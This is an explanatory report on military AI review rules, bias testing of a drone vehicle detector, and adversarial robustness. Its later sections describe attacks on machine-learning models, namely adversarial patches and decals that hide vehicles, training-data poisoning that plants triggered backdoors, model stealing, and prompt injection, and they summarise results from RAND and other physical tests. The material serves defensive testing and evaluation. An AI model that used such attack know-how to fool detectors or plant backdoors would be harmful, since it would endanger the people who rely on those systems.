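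The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The first approval usually comes before engineers have a finished model to test, so the officials have to judge the proposed use and the test plan. By the second, they can look at test results.

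This review is separate from a weapon's legal review and from testing, but Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that all three draw on the same evidence.

The requirement binds the department, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, covers a provision on notification of these waivers. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Without knowing how many weapons officials have refused or sent back, outsiders cannot tell whether the review stops bad systems or is mainly a formality.

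The British directive binds the ministry's staff. The ministry's major organisations have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how they apply the directive. The Latvian brigade would need a decision from its own armed forces, because neither NATO's Review Board nor the European Defence Agency approves national systems.

Wood and Hamilton worry that reviews take too long. Armies have good reasons to retrain a model on recent images from the front, but testing the new version can take longer than building its successor. If reviewers start only when a system is ready to deploy, they may find a fault that engineers have already carried into several later versions. Wood and Hamilton don't think cutting paperwork would solve this, because the testing itself takes time. They propose that legal and military advisers work inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development.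 The advisers would have no power over the company, which could decide when to ask for their help.

Their proposal could catch a badly defined use or a missing test early, when it is easier to fix. A separate decision at the end would still be necessary, because an adviser who has helped shape a system is poorly placed to judge it impartially.

### Which US rules still apply

Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the update as an opportunity for the Pentagon. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton described the existing review as the current requirement. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. It published the earlier versions, so the new one is probably late, though officials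 may have finished a draft. Until a replacement is published, a project team should work from the 2023 text and expect it to change.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter about the Pentagon's rewrite, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might increase the risk to US troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, since an ally might respond by restricting US access to its bases or airspace. In that case, vulnerability to attack would matter even if the incident itself did little military damage.

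The memorandum set a longer deadline of 120 days, or until 3 October, for standard TEVV methods. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had to submit these to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who would review them before publication. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so the agencies may have met the deadline even though there is no public version.

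Two other documents may matter more to a unit that wants to use AI in something other than a weapon. The memorandum ordered a general policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, including requirements for implementation and reporting. It also announced a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If the framework covers models instead of uses, it will not help much in assessing a system against its intended use.

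The status of the Responsible AI Toolkit is less clear. Its risk guide carries no notice of withdrawal, but the guide is voluntary, so it was never binding as Directive 3000.09 is. The guide draws on the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which the directive still includes. But the guide also reflects priorities of an earlier administration, such as treating climate change as a national security issue.

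In January 2026, an order required the Pentagon's AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In June, Memorandum 11 required agencies to align their policies with it. A team can still use the guide's method to organise its thinking, but should ask its own command whether it would recognise a completed assessment.

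### How the procedures compare

The United States and the United Kingdom both have binding rules, but the rules differ in scope. The Pentagon reserves its most senior review for weapons that choose their own targets, while the UK Ministry of Defence covers AI more widely and involves more senior people as the risk rises. The British approach fits the detector better, because the danger depends on what people do with its alerts as well as on whether it is attached to a weapon. The American approach makes it clearer who has to sign, and makes it harder for a team to avoid the review by rating its own project as low risk.

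Their policies also describe the human role differently. The US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy for "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, compares the wording that Australia's partners use and finds that it rests on the same law. Neither phrase specifies how many seconds an analyst needs per alert, so the brigade still has to specify that in its use statement.

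| Procedure | Trigger | Risk rating | Evidence on the three risks | Approval | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles and Review Board | None for national systems | No public scale | General commitments on all three | Left to members, or to NATO for its own systems | The Board's tools are voluntary |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Weapons that select and attack targets themselves, with exemptions | None | Tests against adaptive opponents; technology that relevant staff can explain; steps to minimise unintended bias | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding | Yes, with waivers for urgent need |
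| US risk guide (DAGR) | The team's choice | Probability and consequence, under six headings | Questions to consider, with no required tests | The decision-maker sets the limits | No |
| US Memorandum 11 | AI in military and intelligence agencies | None | Reliability and robustness; no ideological bias; standard test methods due in October 2026 | Left to agencies | Yes, for agencies |
| UK JSP 936 | AI in defence, except low-risk office assistants | Yes | Tests across the defined conditions and at their edges | More senior for higher risks | Yes, for ministry staff |
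| European Defence Agency guideline | The team's choice | None | Metrics and mitigations for each risk | None | No |

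## Testing for bias

Most of these rules call for steps against unintended bias, but they leave testers to decide which groups to compare, how to measure the gap between them and how large a gap to accept. The European Defence Agency, for example, lists "Use a statistical approach" as its only metric for bias. The Latvian brigade therefore has to design most of the test itself, and knowing how bias usually gets into a detector will help it design a better one.

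### Where bias comes from

Bias can begin with the choice of task. If developers sort vehicles only into "tank" and "not a tank", the model never has to learn what an ambulance looks like. Testers can measure how often it mistakes ambulances for tanks only if they label the ambulances separately. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) point out in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* that prejudice can also influence which systems armed forces build and against whom they use them.

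Data collection is a more familiar source of bias. Armed forces have plenty of imagery of some things and very little of others. A car company can film pedestrians from every angle, but Russian and Chinese missile launchers are much harder to photograph, as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out. Data can also be accurate and still skewed. Blanchard and Bruun describe a data set that correctly records where forces have targeted terrorist cells. If those forces watched some communities much more closely than others, the data will reflect where they looked as well as where the cells were.

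People then label the images, and they can all make the same mistake. Suppose annotators working from blurred footage label every pickup with a tarpaulin-covered load as military. If they also label the test images, the model can copy their mistake and still get a perfect score. The brigade could check for this by asking a second team to label a sample from each group, using sharper pictures of the same vehicles.

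Some systems also depend on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the user wants to know. Phone activity might be a proxy for the presence of civilians, and raised arms for surrender. Software for detecting fighters without uniforms has to use proxies, while a tank detector hardly needs them, because a tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing.

Changing the decision threshold can create a gap in false alarm rates even if the model stays the same. A detector gives each vehicle a score, and engineers choose the score above which it raises an alert. Suppose it flags 1% of tractors and 1% of ambulances at a threshold of 0.8, but 2% of tractors and 8% of ambulances at 0.6, because more ambulances than tractors score between 0.6 and 0.8. A unit that lowers the threshold to 0.6 to catch more rocket launchers would get the higher rates, even if the developer's test report contained only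 the lower ones. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), a procedure from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, recommends that assessors review how developers chose each threshold and how much the results change when it moves.

Once a unit uses the system, its operations produce new data. If two villages have the same number of military trucks, but drones fly over one ten times a week and the other twice, the first yields about five times as many detections. Planners respond by sending even more drones there, and engineers who retrain the model on the new footage get mostly pictures of that village. Analysts also tend to correct false alerts but not misses, because they have little reason to review video without alerts. The unit could reduce both problems by flying some patrols on random routes and checking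 a random sample of video in which the detector found nothing.

### Choosing the groups

Smith and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for subgroups that are especially important to the intended use or that the data may underrepresent. The brigade can take most of its groups from its use statement. It should compare results for tractors, buses and ambulances; for farmland and villages; for May and September; and for video from 300 and 800 metres. It doesn't need to compare results by people's age or skin colour, because the statement excludes identifying people. A drone that must hold fire when people are nearby would need those comparisons, and its testers should also report results for people in wheelchairs and people in local dress.

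For each group, testers count the targets that the detector flags (true positives, *TP*) and misses (false negatives, *FN*). They also count the other vehicles that it flags (false positives, *FP*) and ignores (true negatives, *TN*). From these counts, they can calculate the following measures.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning for the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*) | Share of civilian vehicles that the detector flags |
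| False-negative rate | *FN* / (*FN* + *TP*) | Share of targets that it misses |
| Precision | *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) | Share of alerts that are correct |
| Calibration gap | Average stated confidence − precision | How far the detector overstates its reliability when it raises an alert |
| Gap between groups *a* and *b* | Rate for *a* − rate for *b* | Extra errors per vehicle in group *a* |

Testers often report the ratio of two rates as well as the difference. The ratio alone can be misleading, because 0.02% is twice 0.01% but the difference is one vehicle in 10,000. These measures suit software that detects or classifies things, but assessing bias in a language model's advice requires other tests.

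### A 1% error rate that is really 5.5%

Suppose a developer tests the detector on 10,000 images, each showing one civilian vehicle, and the detector flags 100. The false-positive rate is 1%, which just meets the brigade's limit. But 9,000 of the images come from dry, open country, and only 1,000 resemble eastern Latvia.

| Images | Number | False alerts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, open country | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
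| Similar to eastern Latvia | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the test images: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. A developer could therefore improve it without changing the model. If only 100 of the 10,000 images resembled Latvia, the overall rate would be 0.55%.

In use, the brigade would get the 5.5% false alert rate. If 600 vehicles passed under a drone in an hour, the detector would raise about 33 false alerts, instead of the six expected at a 1% rate, and about one correct alert. At 30 seconds each, these 34 alerts would take 17 minutes of an analyst's hour, so the analyst could cover three drones. At the 1% rate, the seven alerts from each drone would take three and a half minutes, and the analyst could cover 17 drones.

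The difference between 0.5% and 5.5% is far too large to be chance, provided the images are independent. With 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for the Latvian rate runs from roughly 4% to 7%. If the developer had only 20 such images and the detector flagged one, the measured rate would be 5%, but the interval would run from about 0.1% to 25%. Testers who compare many groups will also find some gaps that are due to chance, in about two out of 40 identical groups at the usual 95% level. Testers should therefore choose the most important groups before they see any results, and repeat the test on new images if a gap surprises them.

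A real gap in error rates between two types of vehicle can be caused by something other than the vehicles. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of ambulances and 1% of tractors. If most of the ambulances were in villages and most of the tractors were in fields, the detector may do worse in villages, whatever the vehicle. Training it on more pictures of ambulances in fields would then do little good. Testers can check whether location explains the gap by comparing ambulances and tractors in the same villages.

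Testers then have to judge how each gap would affect the intended use. If the detector flags twice as many buses in snow as on dry roads, the brigade can record the problem and carry on, because the detector is approved only until September, before the snow. If it misses 10% of tanks and 30% of rocket launchers, it may still meet the overall limit of 15% because tanks are more common, but the launchers it misses can go on firing. The brigade should fail it or set a separate limit for launchers. For errors that only waste time, testers can multiply the number of vehicles by the error rate and the time lost per error, then add up the results. They shouldn't do this when errors can kill civilians, because enough saved flights would then offset a death in the total.

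### Confidence that holds for one group only

A detector is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its alerts at "80%" are correct. Testers need to check this for each group too. Suppose the detector raises 300 alerts at 80% confidence and 240 are correct, so it looks perfectly calibrated overall. If 190 of the 200 alerts in farmland were correct, then only 50 of the 100 in villages were, and an analyst who relied on the stated 80% would trust the village alerts too much.

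The US Air Force's experimental program from 2021 was about 25% accurate but 90% confident after a change of sensor, a calibration gap of 65 percentage points. General Simpson blamed the training data the Air Force had given the program. A calibration test on the second sensor would have found the problem at once, even if the same test on the first had found nothing wrong.

### Maven in the snow

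The Maven figures from 2024 show a gap in performance between conditions. According to the news platform Nordot, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting, the software's success rate with tanks was about 60% overall but 30% in snow. If a tenth of the test images had shown snow, a rate of about 63% on the others would have produced the 60% average. To judge the drop, a commander would also need to know the human analysts' success rate in snow, since people also find it difficult to spot white vehicles on white ground.

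Maven's models had similar trouble elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the programme, reports that models with success rates of 70% in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. They also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, Manson said the software wasn't adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. US teams gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the models overnight, and began to find vehicles in the long column heading for Kyiv. So engineers can sometimes reduce this kind of bias quickly if they get the right images. A tester would still want to know how well the retrained models found a single tank among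 trees, because a column on a road is an unusually easy target.

These rates are now out of date. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved them to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) that Maven's targeting platform has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. But the achievement it describes from those exercises is a saving in staff time, with about 20 people matching the work of a targeting cell that had once needed more than 2,000. The recognition models could improve a lot or very little without changing that figure. Neither organisation gives a new rate for snow, so a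 unit bound for a northern winter would have to ask for one or run the test itself.

### Who gets taken for a combatant

Bias against groups of people raises legal questions that failing to detect a tank does not. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines these questions. It draws on published literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical weapons and decision-support systems. The report therefore explains how bias could lead to unlawful attacks, but does not measure how often it does.

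The risk of bias is greatest where fighters don't wear uniforms, because developers then have to use behaviour as a proxy for combatant status. A model may learn from its training data that enemy fighters are young men who move in groups and carry weapons. That description also fits hunters, and wedding guests who fire into the air. Someone with a sensory or intellectual impairment may shout or fail to respond, and software may classify either as hostile. According to Blanchard and Bruun, deleting age, sex and ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because a model can find other patterns that correlate with them.

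Surrender is hard to recognise for similar reasons. The workshop participants considered a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, that would hold fire when it detected arms raised above a head. People in some places surrender in other ways, and since surrenders are rare, there are few images to train on. The participants broadly agreed that an autonomous weapon not designed to recognise local ways of surrendering could not lawfully attack people.

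Buildings can present the same difficulty. A weapons depot is military by nature, but a house used as a temporary command post is military only because of what people do there. Software trained on few examples of local religious gatherings might mistake one for enemy activity. SIPRI reports that, according to some of its experts, judgements that rely more on human behaviour are generally more vulnerable to bias.

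If most civilians in the test footage are walking to the shops, software that looks for fighters may have a low false-positive rate even if it often mistakes armed guards for fighters. The test should therefore include many hunters, armed guards, wedding parties and people who don't respond to a warning, and report a separate rate for each group. Some of these groups will be small, so their rates will be uncertain, but they will still be more useful than a precise rate for shoppers.

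Proxies can also distort estimates of how many civilians an attack might harm. Software that counts active phones will miss people who don't have one. The makeup of the population may also change, and SIPRI cites figures that put people with disabilities at around 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during conflict. Suppose a program detects 95% of people without disabilities and 60% of people with them. In a district of 1,000 people, it would miss about 106 in peacetime and 155 during conflict, even though neither detection rate had changed.

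Several rules in the law of armed conflict apply to bias, though none mentions it by name. Forces may direct attacks only at military targets, so mistaking hunters for fighters can breach this rule. They also may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and software that fails to detect civilians will make that harm look smaller. A biased output doesn't automatically make an attack unlawful. Much depends on whether the people responsible could or should have foreseen the error. They must also take all feasible precautions, and SIPRI thinks negligence may be enough to breach that duty.

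Experts disagree about how specific a target profile has to be. Some think a general profile is hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person or object in context, while others think the law leaves armed forces broad discretion. SIPRI considers a criterion to be outside this discretion if it is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors. Bias test results are relevant because a commander who has read that the software mistakes hunters for fighters can hardly claim that the next such error was unforeseeable. Not having run the test would be a weak defence if any competent team would have run it.

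### When error rates should differ

A weapon designed to attack only one type of enemy tank is biased in a neutral sense, and its designers want that bias. The law also requires armed forces to treat combatants and civilians differently. Blanchard and Bruun found that states still disagreed about whether bias could be intended or wanted, and suggested reserving the term for unjustified differences linked to traits such as race, gender and class. That definition would suit a diplomatic debate, but a brigade also needs to know whether a system makes more errors with ambulances or in snow. Its testers should therefore look for every important difference in how the system behaves, then ask which ones are justified.

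SIPRI describes four criteria that experts have adapted from human rights law. A distinction between people is arbitrary if it treats some less favourably than others in a relevantly similar situation, because of an identifiable characteristic, and without an objective and reasonable justification. Hunters from two ethnic groups are in a similar situation, so software that flagged one group three times as often as the other would need a very good justification. It is unclear whether the legal ban on such distinctions covers targeting as well as the treatment of prisoners and others in a force's power. SIPRI argues that forces should prevent discriminatory effects in either case, because they have a duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

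Requiring equal error rates for all groups has several problems. A team can meet the requirement by making the detector worse. For example, raising the brigade's error limit for ambulances from 0.1% to the 1% it allows for other civilian vehicles would remove the difference but put patients at risk. Error rates can also be equal but too high. Software that mistook 10% of men and 10% of women for fighters would treat the sexes alike but still be unfit to choose targets.

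There is also a mathematical obstacle. Let *p* be the share of vehicles that are targets, *FPR* the false-positive rate and *FNR* the false-negative rate. Then:

precision = *p*(1 − *FNR*) / [*p*(1 − *FNR*) + (1 − *p*)*FPR*]

Under label shift, *p* differs between two places, so a detector with the same error rates in both will have different precision, unless it never raises a false alert. The brigade could raise the threshold on a road with few tanks to make the alerts there more trustworthy, but the detector would then miss more of those tanks. The brigade has to choose which measure, if any, to hold equal across the two places.

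It is better to start with a maximum error rate for each group, based on the harm an error would do, as in the brigade's use statement. Testers can then investigate any large gap that remains between groups for whom an error would be equally harmful. If the detector flags 0.02% of ambulances from one region and 0.09% of those from another, both rates are within the limit, but the team should still find out why they differ, because the gap may be much larger where the brigade deploys next.

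### When there are no data for a group

Testers will sometimes have no images of the group they most need to check. They then know nothing about the detector's error rate for that group, even if it performs well on others. Even a small sample helps a little. If the detector makes no errors in 30 independent views of the group, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below about 10%. That might be enough for sorting an archive, but not for choosing targets.

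The obvious remedy is to collect more data. An army can film its own ambulances in every kind of weather and volunteers acting out different ways of surrendering. It can't easily collect such data on the residents of a city it doesn't control. Some experts warned SIPRI that gathering data which represent local people closely may require more surveillance of them and so reduce their privacy. An army that buys a finished model also may not know what the training data contained. Some of the government officials SIPRI consulted said they would never buy a system if the developer refused access to its training data, though it is unclear how many governments agree.

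Testers can also use simulated images, which the European Defence Agency recommends for filling gaps in the data. But a simulation can leave out the detail that confuses the model. Testers can check for this using a group for which they have both real and simulated images. If the detector flags 1% of both real and simulated tractors, its results on simulated ambulances deserve some trust. If it flags 4% of the real tractors but only 1% of the simulated ones, those results deserve very little. The detector could also warn its user when an image looks unlike its training data, but testers would have to check that the warning works, because a person in a wheelchair on an ordinary street may take up too little of the image to trigger it.

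If none of this produces enough evidence, the team can restrict how the system is used, as Bruun and Bo suggest. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature. Smith and colleagues also want the final report to record what testers could not assess and what risk this creates, so that whoever approves the system doesn't mistake a missing result for a good one.

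SIPRI recommends that users of decision-support software have the time and means to compare its output with other sources. Those sources have to be independent of the software's data. If the software estimated the number of civilians in a district from phone activity, a second estimate from phone records will miss the same people. Drone video or a call to someone who lives there would be a better check.

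## Testing resistance to adversarial attack

A bias test measures the errors a detector makes when nobody is trying to cause them. An opponent can look for those errors and cause them on purpose, so a detector that passes the bias test may still fail against a competent enemy. Researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks, but many of the attacks would be hard to carry out in a war. The Latvian brigade can't test every attack, so it first has to work out which ones its opponent might use.

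### Types of attack

In an evasion attack, an opponent manipulates the input to a trained model. Someone who can edit a digital image can use software to find the small changes that most increase the model's error. Few opponents can edit the video inside another army's drone, so the research most relevant to armed forces concerns things an opponent can put in the scene. A common example is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern generated by a computer to cause a model to make errors.

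In a poisoning attack, the opponent corrupts the model's training data, for example by changing labels in a database or placing decoys where drones collect images. This can worsen the model's overall performance or plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a certain symbol on a roof.

In a model-stealing attack, the opponent sends a model many inputs and uses its outputs to build a copy. Model inversion uses the outputs to reconstruct some of the training data. Both help the opponent prepare an evasion attack, though neither causes errors directly.

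A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker has no access to it and has to train a substitute, hoping that whatever fools the substitute will also fool the target. Language models face all these attacks and also prompt injection, in which the text they read contains hidden instructions.

### Which threats are realistic

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published one of the few studies that start from a military use instead of an attack method. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues recommend asking whether the opponent wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do to influence the AI's output, what that would cost, and how the defender could respond and at what cost.

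*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the team's technical paper on its drone test, adds that an attack is contrived if the opponent has an easier or more effective alternative. Someone could use a patch to make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, but could also cover the sign with a plastic sheet. Similarly, an intruder in a military network could add noise to a drone's video to hide a tank, but could probably do more damage in other ways. The second example is open to question, because an army may not notice that one tank is missing from its video, whereas it would know something was wrong if it lost the video altogether.

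The brigade's opponent wants to hide its rocket launchers, and nets are a cheap way to hide them from both people and software, so the brigade should test nets first. Adversarial patterns deserve more attention if the opponent could get a copy of the model. In its use statement, the brigade assumes that the opponent can't, but that assumption should be checked. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, point out that an attacker may have full knowledge of a detector if its developer used open-source software, or if the attacker can obtain the detector and take it apart. A detector on board a drone is easier for the opponent to obtain than software at a headquarters, because drones crash in enemy territory.

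### RAND's image and drone tests

Zhang and colleagues imagined US forces using cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset. In their scenario, AI searches the data from all three sources, and people review what it finds. The enemy wants to stay hidden, so the team concentrated on false negatives.

The first test measured how much an enemy gains from knowing the model. The team trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny images of ten kinds of object. The network labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. The team then attacked it, varying how much the attacker knew about the network.

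| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

The ten kinds of object are equally common, so random guessing would score 10%. Keeping the model secret gave the defender little protection. But these attackers could change every pixel of every image, which an enemy in the field can't do. The images are also so uniform that the black-box attacker's substitute model may have closely resembled the target model. The team warns that results for other models will differ, and recommends that the Pentagon repeat the test on models it uses.

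For the drone test, the team fixed printed patches, the main ones four feet square, to a Jeep and filmed it in the California desert from heights of up to 400 feet. In digital tests, similar patches had reduced the scores of three detectors to almost nothing. In the desert, Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. At around 100 feet (30 metres) the patches did have some effect, as the detectors marked the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above that height they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

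This was a weak test of hiding a vehicle, however. Patches of this kind create false detections on themselves and suppress detections of nearby objects. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy who wanted to hide a Jeep would not put such a patch on it, and say they put one there for convenience. Even in the digital tests, the patches hid vehicles from some detectors but not from others. The team's main score was mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds and labels objects correctly and falls when it raises false alarms. On the detector trained to find Humvees, the larger patch cut this score from 71% to 2%, mostly by causing many false alarms. Average recall, which reflects the share of real vehicles found, fell only from 77% to 73%. On the detector trained on aerial photographs of cars, recall fell from 62% to 1%, so the patch did hide vehicles from that detector.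 A random pattern of the same size had reduced recall only to 38%.

The patches were also very sensitive to size. In one digital example, shrinking the patch or the background to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect completely. The team had prepared only one patch for such changes, and the preparation did not help.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that an enemy would need patches the size of football fields to fool sensors at operational distances, which would be too large for moving vehicles. But the limit depends on the camera as well as the height. If each pixel represents 5 centimetres of ground, a patch 1.2 metres wide is 24 pixels across, whether the drone is low with a wide lens or high with a long one. The brigade should therefore measure how many pixels a vehicle covers at 300 and 800 metres, rather than assume it is safe because both heights are well above 100 feet.

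### Radar, voices and several sensors at once

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected as the aircraft moves, so it works at night and through vegetation. The RAND team trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then digitally added the reflection of a foot-wide metal reflector to the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, mean average precision recovered to 56%.

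Reflectors are cheap and portable, but they appear as bright spots that may prompt the defender to send a camera. The recovery is encouraging, though the team already knew what the reflectors looked like and which vehicles were under them. An army would first have to notice the reflectors and collect its own examples. The team did not test larger reflectors, which it expected could obscure a whole scene.

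In the communications test, software recognised 100 Mandarin speakers from unaltered recordings with 82% accuracy. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced accuracy to 70%, but adding static reduced it to 56% and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Making the recordings quieter reduced it to 75%. These results may somewhat understate the attack's potential, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription software, which it did every time in the team's digital tests. When the team played the altered recordings into a microphone and sent them by radio, the attack stopped working. Even unaltered recordings arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe, so the system could fail without being attacked.

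Zhang and colleagues argue that combining sensors would make attacks much harder, because a printed patch does not fool radar. They did not test this, and they warn that a simple majority vote between sensors may fail. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The team recommends keeping a continuous record of each object even when its label changes. That would help with errors in one sensor, but an opponent may be able to attack several. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), specially made three-dimensional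 objects can deceive all of a drone's sensors at once.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Based on an estimate in the RAND study, hiding a moving vehicle from a detector seems hopeless. Even if an attack succeeds in 99% of video frames, the detector finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, which is once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues think this is often enough for good software to track the vehicle.

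The estimate assumes that each frame is an independent chance to find the vehicle, so the probability of no detection in *n* frames is 0.99ⁿ. This probability is still 37% after 3.3 seconds, and it takes about ten seconds to reach a 95% chance of at least one detection. That would be fast enough for the brigade. But software often ignores isolated detections to avoid false alerts. If the software required detections in three consecutive frames, the average wait would be more than nine hours.

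Frames are also not independent, because one frame looks much like the next. Suppose light and viewing angle change only every ten seconds, and the attack either works or fails throughout each ten-second stretch. It still succeeds 99% of the time, but the average wait for the first detection is now about 17 minutes.

Published experiments suggest that successful attacks cluster in particular conditions. In Du and colleagues' car park tests, patches reduced a detector's confidence to 21% of normal for a blue car in the shade, but only to 75% for a white car in the sun. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) photographed model cars in seven poses with printed decals on them. One pose accounted for nearly all of the average fall in confidence.

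Clustering can also help the defender, because when the drone reaches an angle at which the pattern fails, the detector may find the vehicle in many consecutive frames, as tracking software requires. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, decals beat one model in 29% of cases from almost directly overhead and in none from more than 60 degrees to the side. If the brigade's detector behaved similarly, flying around a suspicious site would be more useful than watching it for longer from one position. The brigade should measure the time to the first usable alert on each pass, since an average over all frames can hide long stretches in which the detector detects nothing.

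### What RAND left out

Zhang and colleagues excluded decoys and attacks through computer networks, though they note that decoys give the defender images for retraining. Decoys matter a great deal to the brigade. If 60 of them each raise an alert in an hour, an analyst who spends 30 seconds on each loses half the hour.

Hartnett and colleagues also did not study small drones that find targets at close range, or test the compact models that run on low-power devices. Their argument about football fields concerns aircraft and satellites that view targets from much further away, whereas a drone diving at a tank will eventually be close enough to see any pattern on it clearly.

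Du and colleagues had already reported a more successful attack at closer range. They put patches about 1.2 metres by 0.8 metres on car roofs and strips on the ground around cars, then filmed from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of normal. A car that normally scores 0.9 would then score between 0.18 and about 0.68, so if the alert threshold were 0.5, only the larger reductions would hide it. The attackers had full knowledge of the model and hundreds of images of the same street and car park, so the conditions were close to the best case for them.

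*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new digital tests, but its physical results are numerically identical to those of Du and colleagues, so they are not a second field test.

In simulation, decals designed by Shrestha and colleagues (2026) defeated a model that outlines vehicles in 69% of near-overhead cases at 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. They barely affected models that, like the brigade's detector, draw boxes around vehicles. Printed decals failed in all 21 photographs of model cars at equivalent distances. If the photographs are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is about 13%. Counting each of the seven poses only once would raise it to about 35%. Neither limit applies to full-size vehicles outdoors.

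By contrast, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the type of detector. The tests used a 1:18 model car completely covered in camouflage, which leaves a detector less of the ordinary car to recognise than a roof decal does. *VFACamou* (2026) presents wearable patterns designed to hide people from drones and reports large drops in detection. RAND's argument about size does not apply to these patterns, because someone on foot can change clothes much more easily than an army can paint a football field.

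These results narrow RAND's conclusion but do not overturn it. Patches on moving vehicles still look like a poor way to hide from distant sensors. At a few tens of metres, an opponent who knows the model may sometimes be able to hide some vehicles. None of these experiments tested a full-size military vehicle against a military drone whose model the attacker had never seen. The brigade can reasonably give adversarial patterns a low priority if vehicles cover few pixels at the heights it flies, while a unit with close-range attack drones should test them.

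### DARPA's SABER programme

On its page about SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), DARPA, the US defence research agency, agrees that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, but concludes more cautiously that the risks to fielded systems remain largely unknown. SABER is meant to build a model red team, a group that plays the enemy, and try it against existing military systems.

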